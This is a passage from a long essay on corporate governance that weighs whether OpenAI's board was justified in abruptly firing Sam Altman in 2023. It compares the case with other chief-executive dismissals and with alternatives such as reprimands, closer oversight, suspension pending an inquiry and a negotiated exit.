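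| Nestlé, Laurent Freixe (2025) | A romantic relationship with a direct subordinate | The chairman and lead independent director, with outside lawyers | Yes, and he reportedly denied it | Immediate dismissal without severance |
| Nvidia, Jensen Huang (2026) | An affair with a suspected Chinese spy | Outside lawyers working for the independent directors, who acted before they finished | Yes, and he confessed | Forced resignation, reversed 11 days later |
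| OpenAI, Sam Altman (2023) | Several matters, mostly in dispute | The directors, using the Sutskever memo, talks with Murati and their own experience | No | Immediate removal, reversed five days later |

BP is the closest match on the principle, because its directors had already decided that the relationships themselves did not justify firing Looney. After an anonymous complaint about them in May 2022, Looney told the board about a small number of relationships from before he became chief executive. The directors found no breach of the company's code and kept him, but got his assurance that he had told them what they needed to know and would behave properly in future. New allegations followed in 2023, and that September he admitted that he had not been fully transparent and resigned. In December the board concluded that he had knowingly misled it in 2022, called this serious misconduct,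 and dismissed him during his notice period.

At least one large company, BP, has fired a chief executive for deceiving its board about something it had been prepared to forgive. BP's directors could act with confidence because they could compare the assurances he gave in 2022 with the facts. As far as the trial coverage shows, OpenAI's directors never asked Altman for similar assurances about safety approvals or his outside interests. If they had, and he had lied, they would have had a much stronger case.

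Nestlé dismissed Freixe, who had run the company for only a year, over a relationship that broke its code of conduct, according to Graphic Online's *From Nestlé to Boeing*. Employees had complained through an internal hotline months earlier, but a first inquiry did not substantiate the complaint. A second inquiry, with outside lawyers, established the relationship. An OpenAI director who feared that a first inquiry would wrongly clear Altman could cite this case. But Nestlé found the truth within months, and keeping Freixe in the meantime did it no obvious harm.

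The Kohl's case involved money as well as secrecy. The retailer's investigation found that Buchanan had steered business on unusually generous terms to a company whose founder he was close to, and had approved a multimillion-dollar consulting contract involving the same person. He had been chief executive for about a hundred days. Ethicast's *2025* lists him with several other chief executives who lost their jobs that year over undisclosed relationships and similar conduct.

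Altman's silence about the Startup Fund resembles the Kohl's case only in that he, too, had an interest his directors did not know about. Kohl's could show that its chief executive had used the undisclosed relationship to direct company money, but nobody has shown that Altman profited from the fund or directed business to it for his own benefit.

Hewlett-Packard's dismissal of Hurd divided people much as Altman's did. A contractor who had worked at company events accused Hurd of sexual harassment. The board's lawyers found that he had not broken the harassment policy but had filed inaccurate expense reports that hid their relationship. The sums were at most about $20,000 by press accounts, which was tiny for a company of that size. Hurd had been a very successful chief executive, and the share price fell by almost 9% over three days, according to Larcker and Tayan. Larry Ellison, who ran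 the software company Oracle, called the dismissal the worst personnel decision since Apple's board fired Steve Jobs. Ellison was a friend of Hurd's and hired him within a month.

Critics of the Hewlett-Packard board said that a warning and repayment would have been enough. The company's lawyer answered that the decision was based on Hurd's honesty and credibility, not on the relationship or the money. The disagreement about Altman is the same, but the evidence in Hurd's case was better. Both sides knew what Hurd had hidden and could argue about how much it mattered, while Altman's critics and defenders still disagree about what he did.

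### Nvidia's reversal

Huang co-founded the chip company Nvidia and had run it for more than three decades. When colleagues questioned him in late 2025, he denied having been unfaithful to his wife, according to Bloomberg's *Whatever. I don’t care* (2026). On 6 November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that he had had a romantic relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China. Nvidia's general counsel went to Huang's house to confront him, and he confessed.

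Nvidia announced that its independent directors had hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm to investigate. After *The New York Times* reported that Huang was also having an affair with an executive at the company, the directors met late into the night and forced him to resign, according to Bloomberg. They could have suspended him until the investigation ended, but they considered what he had already admitted enough to remove him.

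Nvidia's chairman told investors on 17 November that Huang's behavior had been inconsistent with the company's code of conduct and that the board "does not intend to reinstate" him, according to *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* (Kahl, 2026). Five days later the directors voted unanimously to take him back. Nvidia said the board "was satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor" after several discussions with him. The board had also taken advice from senior members of the US government, and President Donald Trump said his intervention had been crucial.

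Governance experts were scathing. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”*, reported that Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale had never seen a weaker board in five decades of studying them. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*, quoted Peter Cohan of Babson College as saying Huang had learned that "he can do anything he wants, and he will get away with it".

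Huang's case bears on Altman's because it shows that a board can quickly change its mind even when the deception is proven. Huang got his job back within 11 days, although he had admitted to an affair he had spent a year denying. Reinstatement also seems to be getting faster. Larcker and Tayan found only two dismissed chief executives whom the same company rehired, one after a year and the other after three.

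Nvidia's directors restored the old arrangement but added safeguards. They kept the investigation going and set up a committee of independent directors to oversee national security and export controls. They are also recruiting a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee rather than only to Huang. They evidently think they can supervise a chief executive who misled people inside the company, provided they have other sources of information. It is too early to say whether they are right.

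### A named breach or a pattern

Each of those five boards could say what its chief executive had hidden. Four had findings from a completed inquiry, and Nvidia's directors, who acted before their inquiry had finished, had Huang's confession. OpenAI's board made a broader accusation and, at least in public, gave less evidence for it.

A pattern can still be a good reason to dismiss someone. A chief executive who slightly misleads the board every month may do more damage than one who tells a single large lie about his private life, even if no single incident would justify firing him. If boards had to wait for one serious breach, a careful deceiver could stay in office indefinitely. But a pattern is harder to check and to answer. Looney could say whether he had disclosed a particular relationship, whereas Altman did not know which occasions the directors meant.

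Keeping the details from the public is a smaller fault than keeping them from Altman. Companies are often vague in public, as the 14 unexplained cases in exechange's data suggest. OpenAI's directors stayed quiet largely to protect Murati, who had given them much of their information, according to the *Wall Street Journal* account that Mowshowitz summarizes. Protecting her could excuse a vague press release, but it is a weaker excuse for never asking Altman about the Startup Fund or what he had told them about safety approvals, since they could have raised both without mentioning her.

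OpenAI has since relied on a similarly general accusation. In October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", which they dispute, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons.

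The 2023 directors may have had one specific breach they could have named. Mowshowitz, relying on the same account, identifies Sutskever as the director to whom Altman said that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. If so, two of the four directors who voted to fire Altman could have checked the claim between themselves, because Sutskever had heard what Altman said and McCauley knew what she had said. They did not need Murati's screenshots or a law firm to do this, although they should still have asked Altman for his version. Coverage of Sutskever's testimony has not included his own account of that conversation.

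Mowshowitz thinks this lie was enough by itself, because a board should fire a chief executive who lies to directors about one another to gain control of the board, "pretty much no matter what". The principle is persuasive, since such a lie undermines the directors who are supposed to supervise the chief executive. It is arguably worse than what Looney did, because Looney misled his board to protect himself and did not try to change who sat on it. How far the principle applies to Altman depends on exactly what he said.

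Mowshowitz goes further and argues that, given what has been reported, either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they are lying about what happened. But the directors could have been honest and mistaken, which became easier to believe after Sutskever's deposition later in 2025 showed how little he had checked. Or the accusations could be true and a milder sanction could have dealt with them. Mowshowitz says the board botched the firing, but he regards this as a distraction from Altman's conduct.

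### Schizer's and Nadella's testimony

Schizer, the former law school dean who testified for Musk, supported the board more cautiously. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. According to The Mendocino Voice, Schizer said a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe.

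Part of that assumption conflicts with Murati's testimony. The jury had watched her testify the day before that she sent a model, almost certainly the same one, to the DSB anyway. Schizer was therefore judging a worse case than the witnesses described.

Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 by then. He had never testified as an expert before. OpenAI's lawyer objected that he knew nothing about AI technology, and Schizer reasonably replied that he did not need to know about it to explain what a nonprofit's board must do. He also said that a board may fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. But a board can also respond to unacceptable conduct with a reprimand, so calling Altman's conduct unacceptable does not establish that he had to be fired.

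Nadella's testimony concerned the board's explanation more than Altman's behavior. According to Wang, he testified that Microsoft had sought clarity from the directors while it prepared to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff if necessary. He denied demanding Altman's return and said Microsoft was trying to stabilize OpenAI. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and might have backed Altman whatever the directors said. Still, the directors would have been in a stronger position if they could have told Nadella about one false statement and shown him how they knew it was false.

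## Would a reprimand or closer oversight have been enough?

The directors might have got the proof they lacked by telling Altman in writing what to change and then seeing whether he did. There is no public record of a formal warning. Neither the trial testimony nor the press accounts of the firing mention an instruction with a deadline, or anyone telling Altman that his job was at risk. But he did hear complaints, and the directors had tried to strengthen the board.

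### What people had already tried

Altman almost certainly knew that the directors were unhappy about ChatGPT's release. He was on the board, and the directors discussed it at a board meeting, according to AIChief's *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman*, which reproduces The Verge's courtroom coverage. Zilis also testified that she had raised concerns about him internally in "a couple of instances", Khaleej Times reported.

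But nobody has said what the directors asked Altman to do about it. They could have told him, for example, to give them two weeks' notice of any public release. If they only said they were alarmed, he may have thought they were complaining about one launch rather than setting a rule for future ones.

The directors also tried to add people to the shrinking board. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists ten names from OpenAI's 2021 tax filing. One of them, Toner, seems to have replaced another, Holden Karnofsky, so there were probably nine directors at a time. By autumn 2023 three of the nine had left and nobody had replaced them.

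Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who wrote a book about Altman, has described a "year-long power struggle about who should be on the board". Altman often rejected candidates and proposed his friends instead, according to TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, a summary of an interview with her.

Altman had only one of the board's six votes, but he could block new directors as long as Brockman and Sutskever sided with him, because the three independent directors needed a fourth vote. That may be why they never attempted a formal reprimand, which Altman's side could also have blocked. The lack of a fourth vote doesn't explain why they never wrote to him themselves, since a director can put a question in writing without a majority.

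The closest thing to a written warning came from Murati. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently gave to Altman, she complained that constant panic about projects and people was causing "chaos and churn". She asked him to bring his concerns about her work directly to her, because "I don't want to find out from others". According to Field, who described the document during the trial, Murati also suggested that when Altman was unsure how something was going, he should "get informed" by asking her and holding in-depth reviews until he understood it.

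In this document, Murati wrote that Altman often told her two things that seemed to conflict: that some person or area was failing, and that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. She did not accuse him of lying. Her description sounds a little like her later complaint that he said opposite things to different people, but he said both of these things to her, and admitting he might be wrong was candid.

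A year after Murati gave Altman feedback, her complaints about him filled much of Sutskever's memo, so the feedback evidently had not solved the problem. This is only weak evidence that a reprimand would not have been enough, because Murati worked for Altman and, unlike the directors, could not punish him for ignoring her.

### The alleged retaliation

The memo's section on "subtle retaliation" concerns what Altman did after Murati criticized him. Sutskever's deposition mentions Diane Yoon, who ran human resources, attending Altman's meetings with Murati. That matches the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, in which he kept bringing the head of human resources until Murati said she would not take her feedback to the board. Both accounts may well come from Murati. It is unclear whether her feedback was the 2022 document or something later.

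A manager who gets serious criticism from a deputy may have ordinary reasons for wanting a third person at their meetings. Murati remained chief technology officer, so any retaliation was mild. But if Yoon really stopped coming once Murati promised not to go to the board, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the timing.

Other employees also approached directors warily because they feared what would happen if Altman found out, according to an anonymous source in *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), a Bloomberg article in The Star. OpenAI replied that its senior leaders' unanimous request for Altman's return proved he was "open to different points of view". The request doesn't prove that, because people who feared him would also have had reason to join in.

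### The case for warning him first

The directors could have issued a written reprimand with little difficulty. In early October 2023, for example, they could have written to Altman and told him to list every outside interest connected with OpenAI, including the Startup Fund, and to attach the Deployment Safety Board's record whenever he told them that a model had passed its safety review. The letter could also have required him to give them notice of major releases and barred him from speaking for one director when talking to another.

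If the board had reprimanded Altman, he would have known what the directors objected to, which he says they refused to tell him in November. He could have pointed out any mistakes. For instance, if the Deployment Safety Board's approval of one GPT-4 enhancement had covered the other two, he could have shown the directors that it did.

The letter would also have made Altman's later behavior much easier to interpret. A busy chief executive can plausibly forget to mention a product launch if nobody has asked to hear about launches. If he fails to mention another a month after the directors have asked in writing, they can reasonably conclude that he doesn't want them to know. BP's directors had this advantage after getting Looney's assurances in 2022. OpenAI's directors could also have shown the letter to Microsoft and the staff, who wanted to know what Altman had done.

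The board probably had time to wait for the results. After stepping down, Toner wrote that the directors had not acted out of a wish to slow OpenAI's work. She then told the *Wall Street Journal* that the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). McCauley did testify that the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to Piedmont Exedra. This is a good reason not to leave the problem for years, but nobody has described a danger that three more months under closer supervision would have made worse.

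A private letter would not have frightened the staff either. Hagey noted that employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $90 billion and were "looking at millions of dollars each". They expected the shares to be worthless without Altman, so the directors put that money at risk by firing him.

It is uncertain how Altman would have taken a reprimand, but he did offer to apologize publicly while negotiating his return, according to people Bloomberg spoke to. The apology would have been for misrepresenting some directors' views when he was lobbying to remove a director. The directors hesitated because an apology for one incident could make it look like the only reason for the firing.

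Altman was bargaining for his job at the time and might have been less willing to apologize when it was secure. He also wanted the board to clear him of wrongdoing, and OpenAI said his memory of the conversations differed significantly. Still, he seems to have answered a specific accusation with a specific concession within days.

A reprimand would also have left the directors free to fire him later, but after firing him they could hardly settle for a reprimand.

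### Why the directors kept their plans from him

On The TED AI Show, Toner said it was clear to all four directors that if Altman had "any inkling" of a move against him, he would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board before it could fire him. Sutskever gave much the same reason for keeping the memo from Altman.

The directors needed all four of their votes to remove Altman, and he had recently tried to get one of the four, Toner, off the board. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint directors who agreed with him and keep control permanently.

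Gwern's argument depends on Sutskever's vote. Without Toner, the board would have had five directors, with three votes needed for a majority. Altman and Brockman would have needed Sutskever's vote to appoint anyone, but by then Sutskever wanted Altman gone and could still have joined D'Angelo and McCauley in firing him. Gwern allowed for this by referring to the votes that Altman "thought he" had.

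Losing Toner would not by itself have ended the majority. But the plan would have failed if any one of the four had changed sides, or any one of the remaining three had Toner left. The fear was reasonable, since Sutskever did change sides within three days of the firing. But he did so because OpenAI might collapse, and a reprimand probably would not have created that danger.

### Did the fear rest on evidence?

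Sutskever wanted secrecy because he expected Altman to make the discussions disappear, and he expected this because he already believed that Altman manipulated people. He came close to assuming what the directors needed to find out. The secrecy then kept Altman from answering the evidence of manipulation. A director who reasons this way can never learn that a chief executive is honest, because suspecting him of dishonesty becomes the reason not to ask him.

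The directors would have had some reason to fear a fight even if Altman had been honest and they had never seen Sutskever's memo. An honest chief executive would also call his allies and his lawyers if he learned that four directors were about to fire him. Altman had more allies than most, and he had tried to remove two independent directors in seven months. He had also demanded to know about the board's contacts with employees.

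On the other hand, Altman had lost both of those fights. D'Angelo kept his seat after Toner objected, and Toner was still a director when the board fired Altman. Altman had also dropped his plan to donate to Will Hurd's campaign when the independent directors opposed it. The search for new directors shows that he was good at stalling, but by November 2023 there was little evidence that he could get his way once board members openly disagreed with him.

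Altman and his supporters fought harder after the firing. McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." Toner said an OpenAI lawyer warned her that she would breach her duties as a director if she did not resign immediately. These accounts confirm that Altman had powerful support, but the directors could not have known about these events when they voted. The events were also reactions to a sudden firing, and a letter asking Altman for better reports might have provoked much less resistance.

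The directors do not seem to have understood how much of Altman's power came from the employees' support. One person told Bloomberg that the directors had not expected employees to rally to him so quickly. They had taken great care to stop Altman from winning over a director, but the staff then won one over.

The directors feared a counterattack, which was a good reason not to tell Altman in November that a vote was coming. But that fear does little to justify their failure to warn him formally during the preceding year, as the problems with ChatGPT, the fund and the safety reviews came to light. They could have raised each problem without mentioning dismissal, because at first they were not planning to dismiss him.

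### How closer monitoring can make a chief executive say less

A chief executive who never lies may still respond to a reprimand by telling the board less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, explains why. Their model starts from directors' two jobs, advising the chief executive and monitoring him, both of which require information from him.

The model has four steps:

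1. The shareholders choose how independent the board will be. More independent directors monitor harder.
2. The chief executive learns something about the company that the directors don't know, and decides whether to tell them.
3. The directors decide how much effort to put into monitoring. Information makes monitoring more useful, so they monitor more if he has told them.
4. If the monitoring succeeds, the directors take over the decision, and otherwise the chief executive makes it. Either way, they can give better advice if he has shared what he knows.

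At the second step, the chief executive can foresee the other two. Sharing information with the board gets him better advice but makes him more likely to lose control. He accepts that risk with a friendly board, but if the board is independent enough, he keeps quiet, and the directors both advise and monitor him badly. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders are sometimes better off with a friendlier board.

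In an invented example, a chief executive gains 10 points from good advice and loses 30 when his board takes control of a decision. A friendly board does this 30% of the time if he tells it what he knows and 10% if he doesn't.

- If he talks, he can expect 10 − 0.3 × 30 = 1.
- If he keeps quiet, he can expect −0.1 × 30 = −3.

He therefore talks. The directors then reprimand him and start watching him more closely. They now take control 60% of the time if he talks and 20% if he doesn't.

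- If he talks, he can expect 10 − 0.6 × 30 = −8.
- If he keeps quiet, he can expect −0.2 × 30 = −6.

He now keeps quiet, so the reprimand has made the problem worse.

The directors can fix this if they have another source of information. Suppose he loses a further 20 points whenever they catch him keeping something from them. He is only 2 points better off keeping quiet, so he will start talking again once the chance of being caught is more than 10%. Even a fairly unreliable second source can be enough if he believes the directors would act on what they learned from it.

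The model fits OpenAI only in part. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders to choose its board. Adams and Ferreira were writing about chief executives who withhold information, but Altman's accusers say he also made false statements. Altman may also have valued the directors' advice little. If advice is worth only 2 points in the example, the chief executive keeps quiet even with the friendly board. That would fit Toner's testimony that the board was used to being uninformed long before anyone thought of firing Altman.

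A reprimand alone would probably have failed. Altman would have known that the directors were watching him more closely, but they would still have depended on his reports.

### Controls that do not depend on the chief executive's word

The directors could have reprimanded Altman and found other ways to learn what was happening at OpenAI. For each of the main accusations, there is a control that would probably have caught the alleged conduct.

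| Control | What it would probably have caught | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Executives brief the directors without Altman in the room | ChatGPT's release; conflicting messages to executives | Anything the executives didn't know or were afraid to mention |
| The general counsel reports to the board as well as to Altman | What Altman said about the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo; possibly the Startup Fund | Matters that never reached the lawyers |
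| An independent chair | What Altman said about McCauley's view of Toner, because the chair could have asked her | Most product and safety matters |
| A yearly audit of executives' outside interests | The Startup Fund | Everything unrelated to money |
| Access to the DSB's records and a full list of releases | The claim about three approvals; the test in India | Tests that nobody recorded |

Access to safety records would have been the most important part of closer oversight. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that there had been three approvals, and Toner later learned that there had been only one. With routine access to the DSB's decisions, she could have learned this the day he made the claim. Microsoft also had members on the DSB, so the directors could have asked someone outside OpenAI.

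Records could also settle a conflict in the testimony about GPT-4 Turbo. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, Toner testified that OpenAI released the model without a DSB review and that Altman told the board the model did not need one. If so, the directors heard the same disputed claim as Murati. But Murati testified that she sent the model to the DSB anyway. Both could be right if OpenAI released the model before the DSB finished its review. A dated list of reviews and releases would have shown the directors whether it did.

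Direct briefings from executives are a weaker safeguard than they seem, since even Brockman and Sutskever evidently did not tell the independent directors about ChatGPT. Briefings need fixed questions, such as what OpenAI plans to release in the next three months, because people often don't mention what they assume others already know. McCauley testified that the board had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. If this was true, the directors could not simply have trusted the other executives instead.

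Staff also need protection if they are to report problems. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to its safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise safety concerns. They have an obvious interest in the dispute, and Forlini reported that OpenAI answered them with an internal memo and a public statement. But employees can become more careful about what they say without knowing who is right. In 2023 the board could have required its own consent before anyone fired or demoted a person who had reported to it.

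Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observed that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Similarly, access to safety records would have been of little use to the directors if Altman had decided which ones they saw. An outside auditor with a right to the original records would have been safer.

Toner's account of the lawyer who told her to resign suggests that OpenAI's lawyers might also have sided with management in a crisis. The directors needed their own lawyer, whom Altman could not dismiss.

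The directors were unpaid volunteers with other careers, so closer oversight would have required at least a small paid staff to read the records and follow up on them. A few million dollars a year for this, though a lot for a charity's board, would have been very little for a company worth around $90 billion.

A chief executive who was trying to choose his own supervisors would have been harder to deal with. Even perfect reports on safety reviews are of little use if the directors who read them can lose their seats for asking questions. The four directors seem to have overlooked the option of appointing new independent directors. Once Sutskever had joined the other three, they had enough votes to fire Altman, and presumably enough to make those appointments too. With two or three more people on the board, they could have reprimanded him, and one person changing sides would not have defeated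 the plan.

Finding good candidates secretly would have been difficult, since any of them might have called Altman. But OpenAI found two new directors within five days during the crisis: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman agreed to both, which made recruiting them easier. Still, the independent directors had wanted to add board members for a year, and when they gained a majority, they fired Altman, who had been in the way, before using it to appoint anyone.

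With new directors and these controls, closer oversight had a reasonable chance of working. If Altman had cooperated, the board would have had the information it needed. If he had hidden records or punished the people who reported to the board, he would have defied a written instruction, which is a much clearer reason to fire someone than a pattern of small incidents. The main risk was that he might have obstructed the directors too subtly for them to notice, as he allegedly did with the search for new board members.

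### What happened when Uber tried

The ride-hailing company Uber tried something similar in 2017. In February a former engineer, Susan Fowler, described in a blog post how the company had dismissed her complaints of sexual harassment. Uber hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate its culture, with the former US attorney general Eric Holder in charge.

In June the directors adopted all of the firm's recommendations, which included an independent chair, stronger board oversight, tighter internal controls, and a review of which of chief executive Travis Kalanick's responsibilities should go to other managers. Kalanick, whose mother had just died, took indefinite leave. A week later, five large investors with about 40% of the votes demanded that he resign, and he did.

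One week was too short for Uber to test milder measures such as an independent chair or an audit, though a supporter of OpenAI's board could say that they failed there. Uber had not yet put most of the reforms in place, and its investors had decided they wanted a new chief executive whether or not the reforms would work.

Kalanick's next actions better support the fear of a counterattack. He kept his seat on the board, and in September he used his power to fill two vacant seats without consulting the other directors. Within days the board approved a plan to end the extra voting rights that he and other early shareholders held. Removing him from his job had not stopped him from trying to change the board, and limiting his power over it did more to solve that problem.

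Independent checks also worked at Uber, though only after Kalanick had resigned as chief executive. Lawyers investigating the security team for the board discovered that hackers had stolen data on 57 million riders and drivers in 2016. Kalanick had known about the theft for about a year, and Uber had not told the public. A board that relied on its chief executive's reports could easily have remained unaware of the theft.

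Uber's investors had votes and used them against Kalanick, whereas OpenAI's had none and mostly wanted Altman back. Newspapers had also covered Uber's scandals for months, so its employees did not need the board to tell them what was wrong. More than a thousand still signed a petition for Kalanick's return. Uber's directors were able to refuse, partly because they could by then draw on four months of investigation.

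## Would suspension during an inquiry, or a negotiated exit, have been better?

Unlike Uber's directors when employees asked for Kalanick back, OpenAI's directors had no investigation to cite. On the Sunday after they fired Altman, they said in a statement that the firing was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI", according to Field. Even someone convinced that Altman had to leave could doubt this, because the board could have suspended him while outsiders checked the accusations, or negotiated the terms of his departure.

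### How a suspension would have worked

In a typical suspension, the board puts the chief executive on paid leave, appoints someone else to run the company and hires a law firm that has no ties to him. The company cuts off his access to its systems so that he can't delete records. The lawyers collect documents, interview witnesses and ask him to respond to each accusation. After reading their report, the board decides whether to reinstate, discipline or fire him.

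Suspending Altman would have taken four votes, the same number as firing him. OpenAI's directors would also have had to decide whether he kept his board seat, because a suspended chief executive is still a director. If he and Brockman had stayed on the board and Sutskever had changed sides, as he did within three days of the firing, the three of them would have needed only one independent director to end the suspension. With Altman and Brockman off the board, Sutskever needed two independent directors to reverse the firing. To make a suspension last, the directors would probably have had to remove both men from the board anyway and leave only Altman's job undecided.

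Murati was a poor choice to run the company during an inquiry, since she had supplied most of the evidence. Investigators would have had to weigh her word against Altman's while she held his job and managed other witnesses. Someone from outside would have been better, and the directors found one that weekend when they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Shear promised publicly to hire an independent investigator and get a full report within 30 days. The directors could have ordered that kind of inquiry before they fired Altman.

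Market Basket's directors fired Demoulas more than three months after suspending him, which would have been a long time for OpenAI to go without a permanent chief executive. But investigators could have checked the most serious accusations against Altman in perhaps two or three weeks by reading the DSB's files and talking to Kwon, Sutskever and McCauley.

A suspension could also have set off a revolt. Altman might have resigned at once, as Brockman did when the board demoted him, and rivals would have tried to recruit the staff while nobody knew who would lead the company. Still, employees who wanted him back would have had some reason to wait for the inquiry's result, and the directors could have told them truthfully that the board had not yet decided.

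### What the directors left out

The directors decided to fire Altman before they spoke to him. Field reports that all four signed the document ending his employment on 16 November, the day before the video call. Altman testified that when they told him, he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos. "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it," he recalled saying, according to Lopatto and Field (2026). They answered that it was too late to stop it.

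According to Toner's deposition, the directors had also not let Altman or Brockman give their side. WilmerHale later noted the same about Altman. Field and Lopatto (2026) add that the directors had not pulled either man's personnel file or asked for the views of Microsoft, other investors or customers.

Some of these omissions are easy to defend. OpenAI's founders had designed the nonprofit so that investors would not control such decisions, and consulting Microsoft would have given it a chance to block the firing. The governance experts whom MacLellan interviewed accepted that the board didn't have to consult investors, although they thought the lack of support hurt it. Leaving out Brockman, the chairman, startled Evan Epstein of UC Law San Francisco. But Brockman was Altman's closest ally and the subject of a second memo by Sutskever.

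The directors' failure to read the personnel files is harder to excuse. Reading them would have taken almost no effort, although the directors may have worried that the head of human resources would tell Altman. The board also chose when to announce the firing. Pozner told MacLellan that announcing it on a Friday afternoon "just looks fishy" and left employees without time to talk it through.

Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". Murati said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Both had a part in that process. Sutskever voted for the firing and could have asked for more time. Murati learned of the decision the night before, by Brockman's account, and agreed to be interim chief executive. Since the two had done the most to build the case against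 Altman, they were not simply taking his side.

The board's haste matters to proportionality because it left the directors less able to tell whether firing Altman was right. They could not know whether a milder measure would work before they had heard his explanation, and firing him then carried a higher risk of a serious mistake than firing him after a few weeks of checking. But the haste doesn't in itself make the punishment too harsh, because if a careful inquiry would have confirmed everything in Sutskever's memo, Altman deserved the same sanction with or without one.

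### Would a hearing have changed the result?

English judges have long argued about this. In 1958 the committee in charge of Brighton's police dismissed the chief constable, Charles Ridge, after a jury had acquitted him of conspiracy but the judge had criticized his leadership. The committee did not first tell him the charges or hear his answer. The House of Lords ruled in 1963 that the dismissal was invalid, even though a hearing might have made no difference. A few years later the judge Robert Megarry gave the best-known reason for requiring a hearing, which is that there have been "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not."

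The rule would not have protected Altman even in England. In Ridge's case, Lord Reid made an exception for people who hold an office "at pleasure", because an employer who needs no reason to dismiss someone has no charge to put to him. OpenAI's bylaws used nearly the same words about its officers. But the directors did give a reason, and because they accused Altman of dishonesty, Megarry's warning applies to them whether or not the legal rule does.

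Altman could have usefully answered most of the accusations. His tax explanation for the Startup Fund would have eased the suspicion of self-dealing, and he could have named anyone who had misinformed him about the safety reviews. But he could not have denied failing to tell the board about ChatGPT.

A single meeting with Altman would probably not have changed the minds of the same four directors. Toner had long ago stopped believing his explanations. Directors spoke to him over the weekend after the firing and discussed his return, but early Monday morning Murati texted him that they were still convinced he had to go.

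Outside investigators would have had a better chance of changing the result, because they could have compared Altman's answers with the records. If the DSB had approved all three enhancements, the most serious accusation would have been disproved. The findings would have mattered most for Sutskever, whose vote was essential and who had relied heavily on Murati. But he still stood by his accusations two years later, so an inquiry might not have changed his mind. Altman would have had a real chance of clearing himself of some charges, but a smaller chance of keeping his job.

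It was at least as important that people accept the result, because the firing failed when they didn't. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have done this herself, but that was a lot to ask of an employee who had given her evidence in confidence. A report by outside lawyers could have legitimized the decision instead. It would also have given the directors something to show Nadella. Lopatto (2026) reported his testimony that firing a chief executive is a serious matter and that, without any details, the board looked like "amateur city" to him.

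Market Basket offers a rough comparison, because its directors removed the same chief executive, Demoulas, twice. In 2014 they fired him without an inquiry, which set off the revolt that brought him back. In 2025 they investigated first, and nothing on that scale followed. They had also sent several of his closest allies home at the start, so the inquiry alone doesn't explain the difference. According to Laster, Demoulas's behavior during the suspension gave the directors further grounds to dismiss him. OpenAI's directors do not seem to have considered that a chief executive with something to hide may reveal it by how he treats the people investigating him.

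### The revolt, and whether the directors could have seen it coming

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技. Murati repeated at the Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted. She is defending her own conduct, but Sutskever reached the same conclusion at the time.

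Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. Nadella testified that he first saw people leaving, then heard them talk of starting a new company, and that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". During the talks about hiring them, Lightcap calculated that it would cost $25 billion to pay employees for the OpenAI shares they would give up, or $29 billion with Sutskever's shares included, Heath reported. No one knows whether Microsoft would have paid that much, and if it had not, some of the 700 might have stayed.

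Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that WilmerHale concluded the directors hadn't realized the firing would destabilize the company. Even Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI every day, had misjudged the staff, and the independent directors had less contact with them. Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley at the company's offices about as often as there were board meetings, and that he believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time.

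The directors should have expected some of the backlash. Employees thought their coming share sale depended on Altman, and Microsoft was bound to protect its investment. The first Market Basket firing had shown how much pressure loyal employees can put on a board. The directors could also have asked Murati how the staff would react, since she knew about the firing the night before and would have to tell them.

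The scale of the revolt was harder to predict, because it depended on a job offer that Microsoft had not yet made. The revolt also grew over three days in which the directors gave almost no reasons for the firing. The employees' petition complained about "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and about the replacement of Murati two days later. With so much money at stake, some employees would have rebelled however well the board had explained itself. But a better-prepared board might have lost only dozens of people and kept the rest of the company together.

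The directors do not seem to have had a successor ready either. They appointed Murati on Friday and Shear on Sunday. In between, they discussed offering the job to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which Toner called in her deposition "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Employees deciding whether to stay could see that the directors had no settled plan.

### Should his leverage have counted in his favor?

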